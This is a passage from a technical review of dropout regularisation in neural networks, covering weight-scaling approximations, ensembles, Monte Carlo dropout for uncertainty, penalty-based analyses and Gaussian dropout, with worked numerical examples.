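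The result still holds with one hidden layer if dropout acts only on that layer and a softmax output follows it. The hidden activations are the same under every mask, and the output scores are weighted sums of the ones that remain. The result also holds at any depth if the hidden units are linear. It fails when a unit that dropout can delete feeds another nonlinear hidden unit.

For instance, suppose a ReLU unit has two inputs, one contributing 2 and the other −2, and each is present half the time. The four masks give sums of 0, 2, −2 and 0, so the unit outputs 0, 2, 0 and 0, an average of 0.5. With halved weights, the contributions are 1 and −1, so the output is 0. The next layer receives 0 instead of 0.5, and the error can spread to later layers.

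Baldi and Sadowski analysed deep networks of logistic units using three relations that apply at every layer:

1. A unit's average output is approximately the normalised geometric mean of its outputs.
2. That normalised geometric mean is exactly the logistic function of the unit's average input.
3. The average input is exactly the sum, over the units below, of weight × p × average output.

Applying the three in turn from the bottom layer upwards gives the scaled network. Only the first is an approximation, and it is exact only if the unit gives the same output in every thinned network. If the outputs have mean E and variance V across the masks, then to second order

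E − (normalised geometric mean) ≈ V(1 − 2E)/(1 − 2V).

The error is therefore small if the masks hardly affect the unit or if its average output is near 0.5. According to the formula, the error can't exceed 2E(1 − E)|1 − 2E|, which is at most about 0.19. The formula is rough because it comes from an expansion around 0.5. For the unit with two inputs, V is 0.034 and the predicted error is 0.023, but the true error is 0.070.

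The errors could still build up over many layers, so Baldi and Sadowski checked a trained digit classifier with four hidden layers of 1,200 units each. They ran 10,000 random masks on a fixed input and compared each unit's average output with its output in the scaled network. The difference grew very slowly from layer to layer and appeared only in active units. Dropout training itself seems to keep the difference small because, as the previous section described, it leaves most units near zero, and a unit that is inactive under nearly every mask adds almost no variance to the layer above.

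### How good the approximation is in practice

Srivastava and colleagues checked weight scaling on handwritten digits by drawing k random masks for each test image, running the thinned networks and averaging their predictions. At about k = 50, the sampled average matched the accuracy of weight scaling, which needs only one pass through the network. With more samples, the average became slightly more accurate than weight scaling, but by well under one standard deviation.

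Warde-Farley and colleagues avoided sampling by using networks small enough to try every mask. Each had two hidden layers of ten ReLU units and a logistic output, which gives 2^20, or about a million, thinned networks. They used seven binary classification tasks: four pairs of digits, two pairs of forest types, and an artificial task with 100 training points. For each task they trained 50 networks with randomly chosen settings. The error rates of the scaled network and the exact geometric mean did not differ significantly on any task.

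They also compared the exact geometric mean with the exact arithmetic mean. The error rates rarely differed by more than 20% in relative terms, except on the artificial task, and never by more than 0.75 percentage points.

These tests count wrong answers, so they can miss differences in confidence. Probabilities of 0.811 and 0.881 lead to the same decision, and two averages can agree on nearly every label even when one is noticeably more confident. Weight scaling is a good substitute for averaging if only the label matters, but the experiments don't measure whether its probabilities are equally good.

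### Does the averaging explain the benefit?

Even if the scaled network is close to the average of the thinned ones, the averaging might be incidental, and dropout might work because training with any noise of this kind makes a network more robust. Warde-Farley and colleagues designed a control for this called dropout boosting. It draws the same masks as dropout and updates only the weights of the selected thinned network. But it computes the gradient from the loss of the whole ensemble's prediction, approximated with weight scaling, instead of the loss of the thinned network's own prediction. A thinned network's own prediction can therefore be wrong as long as the other networks compensate for the error.

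Warde-Farley and colleagues trained 50 networks each with dropout, dropout boosting and plain gradient descent, using matching settings. Dropout was consistently better than plain gradient descent, while dropout boosting was on average no better and often slightly worse. They conclude that the noise alone doesn't produce dropout's benefits, and take this as support for the ensemble view.

The first half of that conclusion is convincing, but the second is less so. Dropout minimises the average loss of the thinned networks, which by the equation above is the ensemble's loss plus their disagreement. Dropout boosting minimises only the ensemble's loss, and it loses dropout's benefit. That benefit may therefore come from the pressure on the thinned networks to agree, as someone who thinks of dropout as training for robustness to noise would expect. The control shows that each thinned network has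 to be trained to get the answer right by itself, but not that averaging them afterwards causes the improvement.

In a second experiment, Warde-Farley and colleagues tested the effect of weight sharing by training 360 separate networks on resampled digit data, each with one random mask that stayed fixed during both training and testing. Their combined prediction had an error of 1.66%, compared with 1.06% for a single dropout network with the same settings, in which the thinned networks share weights. This suggests that weight sharing is itself a strong regulariser, although the separate networks were at a disadvantage because there were only 360 of them and they used settings chosen to suit dropout.

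### Comparison with independently trained networks

Averaging several dropout networks substantially improved the 2012 ImageNet entry, though it should have added little if each network were already equivalent to a vast ensemble. One convolutional network with dropout had a top-five error of 18.2% on the validation images, and an average of five such networks had 16.4%. The first guess was wrong on 40.7% of images with one network and 38.1% with five. Networks from separate training runs evidently still made different mistakes, which the averaging inside each network had not removed.

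Recent work on language models also suggests that an ensemble of smaller networks can outperform a single larger one. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how to get the lowest loss from a fixed 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text when computing power is no constraint. They trained single models of increasing size, with much stronger weight decay than usual to prevent overfitting, and extrapolated to a loss of 3.43 for an infinitely large model. They also trained ensembles of models with 300 million weights each, which differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. Extrapolating to infinitely many members gave a loss of 3.34, or 3.27 with training settings chosen to suit a large ensemble. Three members were already enough to get below 3.43, so the result doesn't depend entirely on extrapolating the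 ensemble.

Kim and colleagues average the models' scores before the softmax, which gives the normalised geometric mean, the same average that dropout approximates. The single model in their comparison was trained with weight decay rather than dropout, so the experiment doesn't measure how much of the ensemble's advantage dropout could have provided. It does show that strongly regularising one model doesn't replace training several models independently.

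Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, found a similar advantage with 100 million tokens. An average of four models had a loss 0.16 lower per token than a single model twice as wide that used the same amount of training computation. They also give a formula that helps explain the limits of dropout. They derive it for a simplified model with squared error, in which an ensemble of K members has the loss

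C_cross + (C_self − C_cross)/K.

C_self is the average squared error of one member, and C_cross is the average product of the errors of two different members on the same input. Averaging removes only the errors that the members don't share.

Suppose C_self is 1 and C_cross is 0.6. Averaging ten members then gives a loss of 0.64, and adding more cannot bring it below 0.6. The huge number of thinned networks therefore helps little beyond the first few dozen. After that, the loss depends mainly on how different their errors are, and shared weights make the errors more alike. When two thinned networks both contain a certain unit and everything that feeds it, the unit detects the same thing in both. All of the thinned networks also come from the same starting weights and training run.

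Independently trained networks can differ more than the subnetworks that dropout samples from one network. Kim and colleagues cite a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li for data in which any one of several features is enough to classify most examples, but using all of them works best. A single network tends to learn only one of these features, and separately trained networks learn different ones. If the theory applies, deleting units from a network that has learned only one feature can't produce a network that uses another. The tuning results fit this explanation. The best members for a large ensemble trained longer and with less weight decay than the best single model, so each was more overfitted by itself.

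A single network can nevertheless hold much of what an ensemble learns. When Kim and colleagues trained one model of 300 million weights to imitate an ensemble of eight, it kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the best regularised model of its size, and its loss was below 3.43. A single network therefore seems to do worse than an ensemble because one training run doesn't find all the useful features, rather than because the network lacks room for them.

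This is consistent with the 360 digit networks doing worse than a single dropout network. Each of those was a thinned network with about half of its hidden units permanently missing, trained on resampled data with settings meant for dropout, while the language models and the five ImageNet networks were complete. Sharing weights makes the individual thinned networks much better than they would be if trained alone, but it also limits how much averaging them can add.

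### Leaving dropout on to measure uncertainty

A standard network gives one prediction and no indication of how much it depends on chance in training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed using the thinned networks to estimate this. They leave the masks on at test time, run the same input T times, and use the mean of the outputs as the prediction and their spread as a measure of uncertainty. For example, the four-unit layer in the previous section gives outputs with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.7 over its 16 masks. Gal and Ghahramani call this method Monte Carlo (MC) dropout. It works on any network already trained with dropout, and they found that ten passes can be enough for a reasonable estimate.

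Gal and Ghahramani's justification comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian starts with a probability distribution over the possible weights (the prior), uses the data to update it to a posterior, and averages predictions over the posterior. Computing the posterior of a large network exactly is impractical, so variational inference chooses a simpler family of distributions and looks for the member closest to the posterior. Gal and Ghahramani chose the family that dropout produces, in which a weight matrix has random columns set to zero. They showed that finding the closest member amounts to minimising the usual dropout loss plus L2 weight decay. The posterior here is that of a deep Gaussian process, a model that assigns probabilities to whole functions.

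In one test, a digit classifier trained with dropout was given 12 images of a 1, each rotated further than the last. It labelled the first five images 1, the next two 5 and the last five 7. On the middle images, the probabilities from 100 passes with dropout left on varied over almost the whole range from 0 to 1, even though a single pass could give one digit a very high probability. A post office could use this spread to decide which envelopes to send to a human.

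They also compared MC dropout with two specialised Bayesian methods on ten regression data sets, using average log-likelihood, a score that rewards both accurate predictions and realistic uncertainty. MC dropout scored best on all ten, but the random masks may not be the main reason. The drop rates were only 0.05 or 0.005, and the predicted variance also includes a constant for noise in the data, which they tuned separately. On the Boston housing data, a drop rate of zero gave a log-likelihood of −2.59, not far below the −2.46 with dropout and close to the −2.57 of the better specialised method.

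### The objection that the spread need not shrink

Uncertainty about the right weights should fall as data accumulate. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) argue in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the spread of the thinned networks need not shrink if the drop rate is fixed. Dropout minimises an average loss over the training examples. Copying every example a thousand times doesn't change that average, so the best weights and the spread don't change either.

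This argument is open to a technical reply, because it assumes that the weight decay also stays the same, whereas in Gal and Ghahramani's derivation it weakens as the data grow. A second example by Osband and colleagues avoids this problem. A linear network estimates the mean of a random quantity by adding up d units, each present with probability p. The standard deviation of its prediction, divided by the mean of its prediction, is always

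√((1 − p)/(dp)).

This ratio is the standard deviation σ of the dropout noise divided by √d. It doesn't depend on the number of observations or the strength of the weight decay. With d = 100 and p = 0.5 the ratio is 0.1, so a prediction of 10 has a standard deviation of 1 whether there are ten observations or ten million.

The failure matters most for a program that uses uncertainty estimates to decide what to try next. In Thompson sampling, the program draws one random network from its current distribution over networks and takes the action with the highest estimated value under that network. Osband and colleagues consider a choice between two slot machines, one of which pays slightly more often. A dropout mask may delete all the units that estimate the value of one machine, and the chance of this never falls. The program therefore keeps choosing the worse machine at some minimum rate, while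 a better method would choose it less and less often.

Gal and Ghahramani's own experiment with a simulated agent shows a similar pattern. An agent that explored by Thompson sampling with dropout reached a certain reward after 25 batches of training, compared with 175 for a standard exploration method. But the dropout agent seemed to stop improving after about 1,000 batches, which they say was because it was still making random moves.

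### Replies and remaining doubts

The main reply came from Gal himself. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, accept that a fixed drop rate is a defect. A network with a fixed rate can reduce its spread only by shrinking its weights, and it needs those weights to fit the data. They therefore let training choose the drop rate. Write q = 1 − p for the drop rate. The Bayesian derivation contains a term that rewards a high value of

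H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q),

which is greatest at q = 0.5. Ordinary dropout can ignore this term because it is constant when q is fixed. Once q can vary, the term pulls it towards 0.5, but the term's weight in the average loss is proportional to 1/N for N training examples. As the data grow, the fit to the data counts for more, and the drop rate falls.

Gradient descent can't adjust q through a mask of zeros and ones, because a tiny change in q either leaves a mask entry as it is or makes it jump. Concrete dropout replaces the mask with numbers between 0 and 1 that mostly lie very close to one end or the other and change smoothly with q. (Variational dropout does something similar for Gaussian noise.)

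Gal and colleagues tested the method on noisy points from a straight line, with between 10 and 10,000 training points. As the data grew, the spread between thinned networks fell, as it should. The drop rates fell from near 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4, which is still high for fitting a straight line to 10,000 points. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that learning the rate improves the approximation, but point out that nothing guarantees how quickly it improves or how close it gets to the true posterior.

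Another reply is to adjust the dropout rates after training. *Rate-In* (2024) adapts them at test time according to how much information dropout destroys. On artificial data, this gave uncertainty intervals that were narrower and more stable than those from a constant rate of 0.10, and also narrower relative to their coverage. Adapting the rates makes the spread of predictions more useful but doesn't by itself make it a Bayesian posterior.

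Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, object to the Bayesian reading more generally. Once training has fixed the weights, every thinned network is fixed too, because each uses those same weights with some set to zero. The variation among them therefore comes from the method and isn't evidence of what the data leave uncertain. In one test, they fitted a model with ten weights to data generated by a model of the same form. None of the 1,024 possible masked models matched the true one, so MC dropout assigned the true model a probability of zero.

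That last point is weaker than it seems, because any finite ensemble gives zero probability to almost every set of weights, even if it works well. Their alternative description of dropout is a better argument. They give each weight an on/off switch, with a prior probability p of being on. A proper Bayesian method would use the data to learn which switches are likely to be on, but MC dropout keeps drawing them from the prior, which is why the spread need not shrink with more data. Concrete dropout solves this only partly, because it learns a rate for each layer but not for each switch.

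MC dropout remains in use despite these problems, partly because it is easy to add to an existing network. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) applies it to a convolutional network and reports a clear peak in accuracy for drop rates between 8% and 18%. It uses 12.5% because that rate, with suitable weight decay, gave the highest accuracy. But the drop rate also determines how widely the predictions spread, so the rate that gives the most accurate labels may not give the most realistic uncertainty.

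## Dropout as a penalty on weights and features

We can take the randomness out of dropout by averaging either the predictions of the thinned networks or their training losses. In simple models we can calculate the average loss exactly, and it equals the ordinary loss plus a penalty related to weight decay.

### Linear regression

Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of features, Σ x_j w_j. Suppose dropout multiplies each feature x_j by a mask entry r_j, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The prediction during training is Σ r_j x_j w_j, with mean p Σ x_j w_j over the masks. Each r_j has variance p(1 − p), and the mask entries are independent, so the variance of the prediction is p(1 − p) Σ x_j² w_j².

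The average squared distance between a random number and a fixed target is the squared distance from its mean to the target, plus its variance. For a target y, the average loss is therefore

(y − p Σ x_j w_j)² + p(1 − p) Σ x_j² w_j².

To cover the whole training set, let X hold one row per example and one column per feature, and let y now stand for the list of targets. Adding up the examples, Srivastava and colleagues get

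‖y − pXw‖² + p(1 − p)‖Γw‖²,

where Γ multiplies each weight by the size of its feature, √(Σ_i x_ij²). The finished model predicts with pw, so it is convenient to rename that product w. The loss becomes

‖y − Xw‖² + ((1 − p)/p)‖Γw‖².

The multiplier (1 − p)/p is the noise variance σ² of the mask. Apart from Γ, the objective is the same as in ridge regression, which is least squares with an L2 penalty.

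With a single feature, the loss is smallest at

w = Σ x_i y_i / ((1 + σ²) Σ x_i²).

Since 1 + σ² = 1/p, this is p times the ordinary least-squares weight, so dropout with p = 0.5 halves the weight. The reason is clearest when the scaling happens during training, because the mask then doubles the feature whenever it keeps it, and half the weight gives the right prediction. When the mask deletes the feature, the weight doesn't affect the prediction. More data doesn't reduce this shrinkage, because the loss and the penalty both grow with the number of examples.

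Now suppose that y = x, so that the least-squares weight is 1, and that the data contain a second, identical copy of x. With weights a and b on the two copies and p = 0.5, the loss is proportional to

(1 − a − b)² + a² + b².

This is smallest when a and b are both 1/3. The total weight is then 2/3, compared with 1/2 for a single copy, and the loss falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Dropout therefore favours spreading a prediction over redundant features, because a mask is less likely to delete all of them than a single feature. With k copies the total weight is k/(k + σ²), which is 0.91 for ten copies at p = 0.5.

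An ordinary L2 penalty also spreads weight evenly over identical copies of a feature, but it lacks Γ. Because multiplicative noise grows with the feature, the dropout penalty stays the same when a length is measured in centimetres instead of metres and its weight is rescaled to match, while the L2 penalty on that weight falls by a factor of 10,000. Srivastava and colleagues describe Γ as scaling each weight by the standard deviation of its feature, but this is right (up to a constant) only for features that average zero. A feature that always equals 100 has a standard deviation of zero, yet dropout still penalises its weight heavily.

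### Logistic regression and rare features

Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, extended the calculation to logistic regression, which is the single logistic unit described earlier. If z is the log-odds of yes and y is 1 for yes and 0 for no, the loss is −yz + ln(1 + e^z). Scaled dropout replaces z by a noisy version z̃ with the same mean. The first term is linear in z, so its average doesn't change, and the penalty comes entirely from the second:

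R(w) = Σ_i [E ln(1 + e^(z̃_i)) − ln(1 + e^(z_i))].

The labels do not appear in this formula, so the penalty depends on the features and the model's predictions but not on whether those predictions are correct.

For small noise, the penalty is about half the curvature of ln(1 + e^z) times the variance of z̃. Write π_i for the probability of yes that the model gives for example i. The curvature is π_i(1 − π_i), so

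R(w) ≈ ½ · ((1 − p)/p) · Σ_i Σ_j π_i(1 − π_i) x_ij² w_j².

An L2 penalty charges the same price for every squared weight. Here the price of w_j² depends on how often feature j is active and on how unsure the model is when it is. Consider two words in a collection of 1,000 documents. The first appears in 10 of them, and the model is 95% sure of its answer each time, so the sum for that word is 10 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.475. The second appears in 500 documents on which the model is undecided, which gives 500 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 125. A large weight on the rare word costs about 260 times less. (Additive noise on the features can't distinguish the two words in this way, because its penalty multiplies the sum of all squared weights by a single measure of uncertainty.)

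Wager and colleagues call this adaptive regularisation. They point out that a rare, informative feature benefits only if the model makes confident predictions whenever the feature is active, which usually requires other features that support the same prediction.

They tested the idea on artificial data with 50 informative features, each active in 4% of examples, and 1,000 useless features that were always active. All the features had the same average squared size, so rescaling by Γ could not explain any difference between dropout and L2. With 75 training examples and the best settings for each method, dropout correctly classified 73% of the examples that contained an informative feature, compared with 66% for L2. Over all examples, accuracy was only 55% for dropout and 53% for L2, because four fifths of the examples contained no informative feature and had random labels, with both classes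 equally likely.

The dropout penalty also beat L2 on six classification tasks with real documents, by 0.6 to 1.9 percentage points. These experiments used the approximate formula instead of random masks, so the gains did not come from gradient noise.

Since the penalty doesn't use labels, Wager and colleagues also estimated it from unlabelled documents. This raised accuracy further on five of the six tasks, for example from 88.7% to 89.2% on a set of film reviews. On the sixth, a smaller set of reviews, it lowered accuracy from 81.2% to 80.3%.

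### Where dropout and L2 choose different solutions

The approximation becomes poor when weights are large. Helmbold and Long (2014), in *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout*, studied the exact penalty instead. Take one feature equal to 1, with p = 0.5. At a weight of 1, the exact and approximate penalties are both about 0.10. At a weight of 4 they are 0.33 and 0.14, and at a weight of 8 they are 0.35 and 0.01. The approximation falls back towards zero because the model becomes certain of its answer. The exact penalty instead levels off at

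(1 − p) ln 2,

or about 0.35. When the mask deletes the only useful feature, the model can do no better than give each answer a probability of one half, which costs ln 2, and this happens a fraction 1 − p of the time.

The limit is proportional to the fraction of examples in which the feature is active, so it is 0.014 for a feature active in 4% of examples. The exact analysis therefore still shows a preference for rare features, although this preference no longer depends on the model being confident.

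With two features the contrast with L2 is sharper. The table gives the exact penalty for one example in which both features equal 1, again with p = 0.5:

| Weights | Dropout penalty | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 0.33 | 16 |
| 4 and 4 | 0.17 | 32 |
| 4 and −2 | 1.06 | 20 |

Adding a second weight of the same sign doubles the L2 penalty but halves the dropout penalty, because the second feature can substitute for the first. Adding a weight of the opposite sign raises the L2 penalty by only a quarter but triples the dropout penalty. A model with all its weights at zero has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, and no penalty, so training on this example would never end at the weights in the last row. Helmbold and Long prove that if two features contribute to the output with opposite signs on some example, the penalty grows without limit as their weights are scaled up together. This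 is the clearest mathematical support for the claim that dropout discourages co-adaptation, though it covers only cancellation within a linear model.

These preferences help on some problems and hurt on others. Helmbold and Long constructed examples of each using the full data distribution rather than a sample, so overfitting played no role.

In one example where L2 does better than dropout, the right answer is always yes, and each of n features votes yes or no. The first feature is correct 90% of the time. On each example, just over half of the other n − 1 are correct, so a majority vote among them is never wrong. A weak enough L2 penalty finds this majority vote. Dropout with p = 0.5 relies too much on the first feature and is wrong at least 10% of the time. The proof covers n = 4 and every even n above 125. Dropout fails because the majority wins by only one vote, and deleting half of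 the voters at random often reverses the result. Spreading a prediction over many features therefore protects it against dropout only if the features mostly agree.

In an example that suits dropout, the answer is again always yes, and the two features take the values (1, 0), (−0.001, 1) or (0.1, −1). Classifying all three correctly requires the first weight to be more than ten times the second. An L2 penalty with λ between 0.01 and 1 keeps the first weight too small, so the classifier gets at least one seventh of cases wrong. With dropout, the classifier makes no errors at any drop rate up to one half, because dropout's penalty on a single large weight is limited.

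Helmbold and Long pair this example with a third one, on which L2 makes no errors and dropout is wrong at least a third of the time. Both results occur with the same settings, such as λ = 0.01 and a drop rate of one half, which rules out the explanation that one method was simply stronger than the other.

### Solvable networks with a hidden layer

In the models so far, dropout acts on fixed inputs. Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, analysed a network with one hidden layer of r linear units and dropout on that layer. They assumed squared error and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. If v_i is the vector of weights into hidden unit i and u_i the vector of weights out of it, averaging over the masks adds the penalty

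((1 − p)/p) Σ_i ‖u_i‖² ‖v_i‖².

The product ‖u_i‖‖v_i‖ measures how much unit i contributes. Mianjy and colleagues prove that at every global minimum, all the hidden units contribute equally. With one input, one output and two hidden units, the problem is the same as the one with two copies of a feature. If the right overall weight is 1 and p = 0.5, each hidden unit contributes 1/3.

Larger networks of this kind also lose their weaker components. A linear network multiplies its input by a matrix, which can be split into independent directions, each with a strength called a singular value. At the minimum, the dropout penalty is ((1 − p)/p)/r times the square of the sum of these strengths, where r is the number of hidden units. Suppose the correct matrix has strengths 4 and 1, the hidden layer has two units, and p = 0.5. The best solution under dropout has strengths 2.67 and 0, so the network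 loses the weaker direction and both hidden units carry the stronger one. The penalty weakens as the layer gets wider. With a hundred hidden units and the same p, the strengths would be about 3.95 and 0.95.

In simulations with 80 inputs, 120 outputs and 20 or 80 hidden units, training with random masks reached the predicted minimum, and the units' contributions quickly became equal. Mianjy and colleagues left non-linear units and deeper networks to future work.

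Non-linear units are harder to analyse, but *Analytic theory of dropout regularization* (Mori and Mignacco, 2025) uses methods from statistical physics to derive exact equations for one case. A fixed "teacher" network labels random inputs, with some random error, and a "student" network with one hidden layer learns from these labels. The units have an S-shaped response, the output weights are fixed, and the networks have a very large number of inputs. Each training step uses a new example.

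In the simplest case, the teacher has one hidden unit and the student has two. Each student unit's weights have one part in the teacher's direction and another learned from noise. If the two units' noise parts are unrelated, they partly cancel in the output. Without dropout, both units learn from the same examples and the same errors, so their noise parts are similar and add up.

According to the equations, dropout lowers the correlation between two units' leftovers to p at the start of training. A unit learns only when the mask keeps it, so the squared length of its leftover grows in proportion to p. The overlap between the two leftovers grows only when the mask keeps both units, so it grows in proportion to p². But dropout also makes each unit move towards the teacher more slowly. With moderate label noise (standard deviation 0.3), p = 0.68 gave a substantially lower final error than no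 dropout, even though each unit was less well aligned with the teacher.

Dropout helps more when the labels are noisier. With a learning rate of 1, the formula for early training gives a best keep probability of about 0.91 without label noise and about 0.34 when the noise has variance 1. But Mori and Mignacco also find that when the learning rate and keep probability are tuned together, the best choice in this early phase is no dropout. Smaller steps can therefore provide some of the same benefit.

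Strong dropout can also prevent the student from specialising when the teacher has several hidden units. Each student unit starts as an equal mixture of all the teacher's units and normally comes to specialise in one of them. When the student and teacher are the same size and the learning rate is small, the student never specialises if the keep probability is below a critical value.

In a follow-up, *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning*, Mignacco and Mori (2025) let p change during training and calculated the schedule that gives the lowest final error. For the student with two units, the best schedule uses no dropout at first, while the units quickly align with the teacher, then gradually lowers p to reduce the correlation between their leftovers. Dropout begins sooner and p falls more steeply when there is more label noise, and p stays close to 1 throughout when there is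 little.

It is too early to use this schedule for large networks. Mignacco and Mori trained a convolutional network on photographs, but they used it to test a schedule for ordering easy and hard examples, not a dropout schedule. The model also uses each example only once, so it can't overfit by memorising a small training set.

### Two effects in deep networks

The linear-regression formula is also exact for non-linear networks of any depth if the loss is squared error and dropout acts only on the last hidden layer, whose activations then take the place of the features. When dropout also acts on earlier layers, the average loss generally has no simple form, for the same reason that weight scaling stops being exact.

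Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, therefore used an approximation for deep networks. They also argued that a penalty can explain only part of what dropout does. Its explicit effect is the change in the average loss, which all the formulas above describe. Its implicit effect comes from the gradient noise that the random masks cause, the same noise that slows training. (The terms vary between papers, and the "implicit bias" in the title by Mianjy and colleagues is an explicit effect in this sense.)

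To separate dropout's explicit effect on the average loss from the effect of its gradient noise, Wei and colleagues drew k masks for each training example and averaged the k losses before computing the gradient. This leaves the average loss unchanged but divides the variance of dropout's gradient noise by k. If only the explicit effect mattered, changing k would make little difference to the trained network.

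They trained LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time, on two small text datasets, Penn Treebank (about 0.9 million tokens) and WikiText-2 (about 2.1 million). The drop rate was 0.4. The networks used DropConnect on some weights as well as ordinary dropout, so the results reflect their combined effect. The scores are perplexities on held-out text, calculated as e raised to the average loss per token, and lower is better.

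| Training method | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 122.2 | 144.1 |
| Best L2 penalty | 112.0 | 137.5 |
| Dropout, 32 masks per example | 89.1 | 98.1 |
| Dropout, 8 masks per example | 83.8 | 95.9 |
| Standard dropout, 1 mask per example | 73.8 | 91.0 |
| Explicit penalty formula, no masks | 84.5 | 92.3 |
| Explicit penalty formula plus artificial noise | 73.0 | 84.6 |

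Using 32 masks removes most of the gradient noise from dropout and leaves mainly the explicit effect. The explicit effect accounts for about two thirds of dropout's improvement on Penn Treebank and 87% on WikiText-2. The rest of the improvement is lost when the noise is removed.

Using more masks might have hurt for some other reason, so Wei and colleagues also added the noise back. They computed the gradients for two extra masks and added their difference, which is zero on average, to the update at the right scale. With four masks per example plus this noise, the networks did as well as with standard dropout. This is strong evidence that the noise itself helps, because the average loss was the same throughout.

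The explicit penalty in the table is a deep version of the one for logistic regression. Let h_j be the activation of unit j in some layer, let J hold the rates at which the network's outputs change with those activations, and let H hold the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. For small noise, the penalty from that layer is about

½ · ((1 − p)/p) · Σ_j h_j² (JᵀHJ)_jj,

and the penalties of the layers add up. For a single logistic unit this reduces to the formula of Wager and colleagues. The penalty is large when strongly active units have a large influence on outputs about which the network is unsure. With a softmax output, H gives the most weight to words that the network considers plausible but not certain. This weighting turned out to be essential. When Wei and colleagues treated all the outputs equally, the best perplexity on Penn Treebank was 108.8, hardly better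 than with L2.

The formula did better than dropout with 32 masks, so it does not exactly reproduce the explicit effect. One possible reason is that Wei and colleagues multiplied the sum by 2/3 at their drop rate of 0.4, which is twice the coefficient from the expansion. Combined with artificial noise, the formula matched or beat standard dropout on both data sets, but the combination isn't a practical replacement because each training step takes seven to eight times as much computation.

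Less is known about how gradient noise improves generalisation. Zhang and Xu (2022) found in *Implicit regularization of dropout* that the incoming weights of hidden units trained with dropout tend to line up along a few directions, which makes the network simpler. They also found that dropout leads to flatter minima than standard gradient descent. Their theory mainly covers dropout in the last hidden layer, although their experiments cover dropout in general.

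The implicit effect also depends on the amount of data. Wei and colleagues repeated the test with a Transformer on WikiText-103, which has about 103 million tokens. Perplexity was 29.5 without regularisation, 23.4 with standard dropout, and 23.1 with two or four masks per example, so the gradient noise no longer helped. When they trained on a fifth of the data, four masks did slightly worse than one, at 47.4 against 46.1. The Transformer's drop rate was only 0.1, which may also have made the noise less important than in the LSTM experiments. A second architecture trained on the full data set did better with less noise, improving from 34.2 with one mask to 32.7 with four. With that much text, the explicit penalty provided all of the benefit, and the gradient noise was at best harmless.

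## Continuous noise on activations

When the noise is small, the penalties in the previous section depend on the mask only through its variance, (1 − p)/p. Any random factor with mean 1 and the same variance should therefore have nearly the same explicit effect, even if it never deletes a unit. A normal distribution is the obvious choice for this factor.

### Gaussian dropout

Gaussian dropout multiplies each activation h by its own random number with mean 1 and variance σ². This is the same as adding noise whose standard deviation is σ times the activation, so h becomes

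h + σhε,

where ε is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The average factor is 1, so the trained network needs no correction.

Srivastava and colleagues match the two kinds of dropout by setting σ² = (1 − p)/p. The masks then have equal means and variances, but they treat individual activations very differently:

| Keep probability p | Matching σ | Activations that binary dropout sets to zero | Activations whose sign Gaussian dropout flips |
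|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 20% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 50% | 16% |

Gaussian dropout practically never multiplies an activation by exactly zero, but it can flip the activation's sign. A ReLU unit never outputs a negative number, so a flipped sign gives the next layer an input during training that it will never receive afterwards.

The layer of four units from the section on how dropout works has activations 2, 1, 4 and 3 and outgoing weights 0.5, −1, 0.25 and 1. With σ = 1, the noise factors might be 1.2, 0.5, −0.3 and 1.4. The output is then 1.2 − 0.5 − 0.3 + 4.2 = 4.6, compared with 4 without noise. If the right answer is 3, the error is 1.6 and the gradients for the four weights are 3.84, 0.8, −1.92 and 6.72. All four weights change, whereas binary dropout would leave the weights of dropped units unchanged. The third weight moves in the opposite direction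 to the others because the noise changed the sign of its activation.

Binary and Gaussian masks with the same mean and variance give exactly the same average loss under squared error when only the last hidden layer is noisy, because the ridge penalty depends only on those two quantities. With other losses they can differ when weights are large. In logistic regression with one feature equal to 1 and p = 0.5, the binary penalty is 0.33 at a weight of 4 and levels off at about 0.35. The matching Gaussian penalty is 0.41 at a weight of 4 and 0.72 at 8, and keeps rising by about 0.08 per unit of weight. The penalty grows because Gaussian noise can flip the feature's sign and make the model confident of the opposite answer, whereas binary dropout can only delete the feature, which leaves the model undecided. Helmbold and Long's example in favour of dropout relied on a bounded penalty for a single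 large weight, which Gaussian dropout does not have.

(Scaling an activation has the same effect as scaling all its outgoing weights, so Gaussian dropout can also be read as uncertainty about the weights, which the next section covers.)

### Why the difference should shrink in wide layers

A unit in the next layer receives only a weighted sum of the noisy activations. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent random numbers is approximately normal whatever their distributions, as long as no small group of them dominates the sum.

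Suppose 100 units each contribute 1 to a sum. With binary dropout at p = 0.5, each contribution becomes 0 or 2, so the sum can be any even number from 0 to 200. It lies between 80 and 120 about 96% of the time. With the matching Gaussian mask, the sum is exactly normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, and lies in that range about 95% of the time, so the next unit's input has nearly the same distribution under either mask.

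Wang and Manning used this fact in 2013 to speed up dropout for logistic regression. They replaced the random masks with a normal approximation of the sum, whose mean and variance are easy to calculate. According to Srivastava and colleagues, this trained faster than ordinary dropout and generalised better, but the assumptions behind it become less reliable with more layers.

The argument has two limits even in a single wide layer. First, it depends on how many units contribute substantially to the sum, and dropout tends to leave most units near zero. If ten units out of a thousand provide nearly all of the sum, it behaves like a sum over ten units. Second, the gradient for a weight is the error multiplied by one masked activation, so the shape of the mask still affects each update.

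### The first comparison

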